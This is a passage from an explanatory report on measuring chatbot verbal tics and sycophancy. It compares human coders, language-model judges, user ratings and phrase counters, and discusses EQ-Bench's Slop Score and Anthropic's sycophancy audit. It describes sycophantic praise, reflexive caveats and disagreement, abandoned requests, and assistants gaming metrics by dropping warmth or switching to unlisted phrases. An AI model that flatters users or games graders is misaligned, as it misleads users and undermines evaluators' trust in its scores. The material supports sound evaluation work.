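| Human coders | Can judge whether a remark suited its context | How the actual user felt, and faults too rare for a small sample |
| Language-model judges | Can apply a coding guide to every reply | Faults the judge can't recognise reliably |
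| User ratings | Come from the people the assistant serves | Which part of the reply earned the rating, and harm the user doesn't notice |
| Phrase counters | Cheap, and exactly repeatable | New wordings, and whether a use was appropriate |

An evaluator should test a language-model judge against human coding before relying on it. Kim and colleagues did so for 14 behaviours using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the judge's detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that it finds). They rejected plain accuracy because most behaviours are absent from most replies, so a judge can be over 95% accurate largely by answering "no". Their panel of three judges had an average F1 of 80%, with at least 90% on refusals but no more than 70% on some behaviours, including claims to be a person.

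A judge with a respectable F1 can still misstate how often a fault occurs. If 120 replies contain stock praise, a judge with 90% precision and 75% recall will flag 100 replies, and a judge with 75% precision and 90% recall will flag 144. Both have an F1 of 82%. The evaluator can correct the count by multiplying it by precision and dividing by recall, provided that the hand-coded sample resembles the rest of the replies. Judges may also be biased towards long replies or the reply they see first, which matters most when a judge chooses between two replies.

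User ratings are authentic but vague. Doğruöz and Skantze point out that when users give a chatbot one to five stars, nobody knows what each person was rating. Comparisons between replies are easier to interpret. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a system that occasionally interrupts people's ordinary chats to ask whether they prefer their current model's response or another model's. LMSYS (2024) adjusted its Chatbot Arena rankings for the length of answers and their number of headings, bold phrases and list items. That adjustment would account for a compliment only through its length. A developer could also adjust for the number of stock openers, but the votes would still not show whether an assistant abandoned requests later in the conversation.

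Counting stock phrases is the crudest method and often the most practical. *Slop Guard* (2026) describes a tool that scans prose for patterns common in machine writing. Its developer wanted something quick and mechanical, "a linter rather than a critic" (a linter is a program that checks text or code against fixed rules). Developers can run such a tool on every new version of an assistant and would see immediately if "What a great question!" became twice as common. They would miss a switch to an unlisted phrase such as "Good thinking!", and lists made for English transfer poorly to Chinese.

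Counters and coders work well together. Suppose a counter flags 2,000 of 10,000 replies. Coders read 200 of the flagged replies and find unwarranted praise in 150, then read 200 of the unflagged ones and find it in six. The estimate for the whole set is (2,000 × 75% + 8,000 × 3%)/10,000, or 17.4%. The counter alone would have given 20%, and checking only the flagged replies would have given 15%. New wordings found in the six unflagged replies can also be added to the counter's list.

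### Existing scores and what they leave out

The Slop Score from EQ-Bench, a set of tests for language models, is one of the most transparent published measures of verbal tics. According to Wu and colleagues, it combines overused words, contrast constructions such as "not X but Y", and three-word sequences, with published weights for each. Anyone can therefore recalculate the score or object to a weight. But it was designed for creative writing and essays.

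A low Slop Score is weak evidence about how an assistant behaves in conversation. The score doesn't measure whether a reply answered the question, and an assistant could end every message with "Anything else?" while using few of the words typical of machine-written fiction. EQ-Bench's creative-writing test also measures repeated words and phrases, but again only in stories.

Anthropic's sycophancy audit is closer to conversation. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an earlier version, in which one model played the user and anyone else in a simulated scenario, and a separate model scored the tested model's behaviour on about 30 qualities. Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 for sycophancy and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Each model went through roughly 4,000 investigations. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable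 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) gives the number of scenarios as roughly 2,000. The two figures are consistent if Anthropic ran each scenario twice, as it did in the earlier version.

With so many investigations, the difference of 0.17 is probably not due to chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1, chance would rarely produce a difference above 0.06, even if both runs of a scenario always scored the same. What the difference means for a user is much harder to know, because an average of 1.60 could come from 60% of investigations scoring 2 and the rest 1, which would be trivial, or from about 7% scoring 10 and the rest 1, which would be alarming.

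The audit also defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, so the average doesn't show which of the three declined. The average doesn't measure how often sycophancy occurs in everyday conversations, because Anthropic chose the scenarios to probe for problems. A sycophancy score doesn't cover topic drift, needless local remarks, abandoned requests or routine closing offers.

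### How an assistant can meet a target without improving

A score becomes less trustworthy once a developer trains an assistant to improve it. For example, the easiest way to eliminate unwarranted praise is to eliminate warmth. If a user writes, "My father died last week. How do I cancel his phone contract?" and the assistant replies only "Call the provider," the reply passes a test for stock pleasantries even though it ignores the death.

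The evaluator can expose this by measuring omissions. Coders mark the user messages that call for sympathy, congratulations or an honest assessment before they see the replies, which might sway them. Suppose they mark 40 of the 400 messages, and the original assistant responds suitably to 36 of them and the curt one to eight. Omissions have risen from 10% to 80%, although unwarranted praise may have fallen from 22.5% to 1%.

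Other targets need partners too:

| Target | How to meet it without improving | Paired measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer listed phrases | Switch to unlisted compliments | Human coding of unflagged replies |
| Shorter replies | Leave out steps or compress the prose | Requests completed, and how quickly readers find the answer |
| Fewer ignored local remarks | Never mention the surroundings | Share of urgent events that the assistant mentions |
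| More first-attempt repairs | Accept every objection | Correct answers kept when the user is wrong |
| Fewer turns to end | Close before the user has finished | Users who soon return with the same request |
| Less sycophancy | Object to everything | Correct statements accepted without a quibble |

A short response can still be hard to read. Wu and colleagues describe a user who found GPT-6 Astra's prose denser and harder to read than that of earlier GPT models. This is one person's impression, but it is a reason to time how long people take to find the answer in a response, as well as counting the response's words.

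The last row of the table may already describe a real problem. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, Horn (2026) complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic keep adding caveats or minor disagreements, even when the answer is simply "yes". One of Horn's examples comes from Opus 5.5, the model with the better sycophancy score. Horn lists avoidance of sycophancy among the possible causes but does not report how often the problem occurs. An evaluator could test the complaint by giving the assistant 200 plainly true statements and counting the replies that object to them.

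Paired measures can also be gamed if the developer trains on them. The blog post *on slop 1* describes repeatedly revising a text against automatic graders. After six rounds, the text's slop score is usually at or near zero, but the post calls one grader "still hackable". A zero from the grader that guided the revisions mainly shows that the text satisfies that grader. Developers should therefore keep some conversations, and preferably some human coders, out of training and use them only to check the finished assistant.
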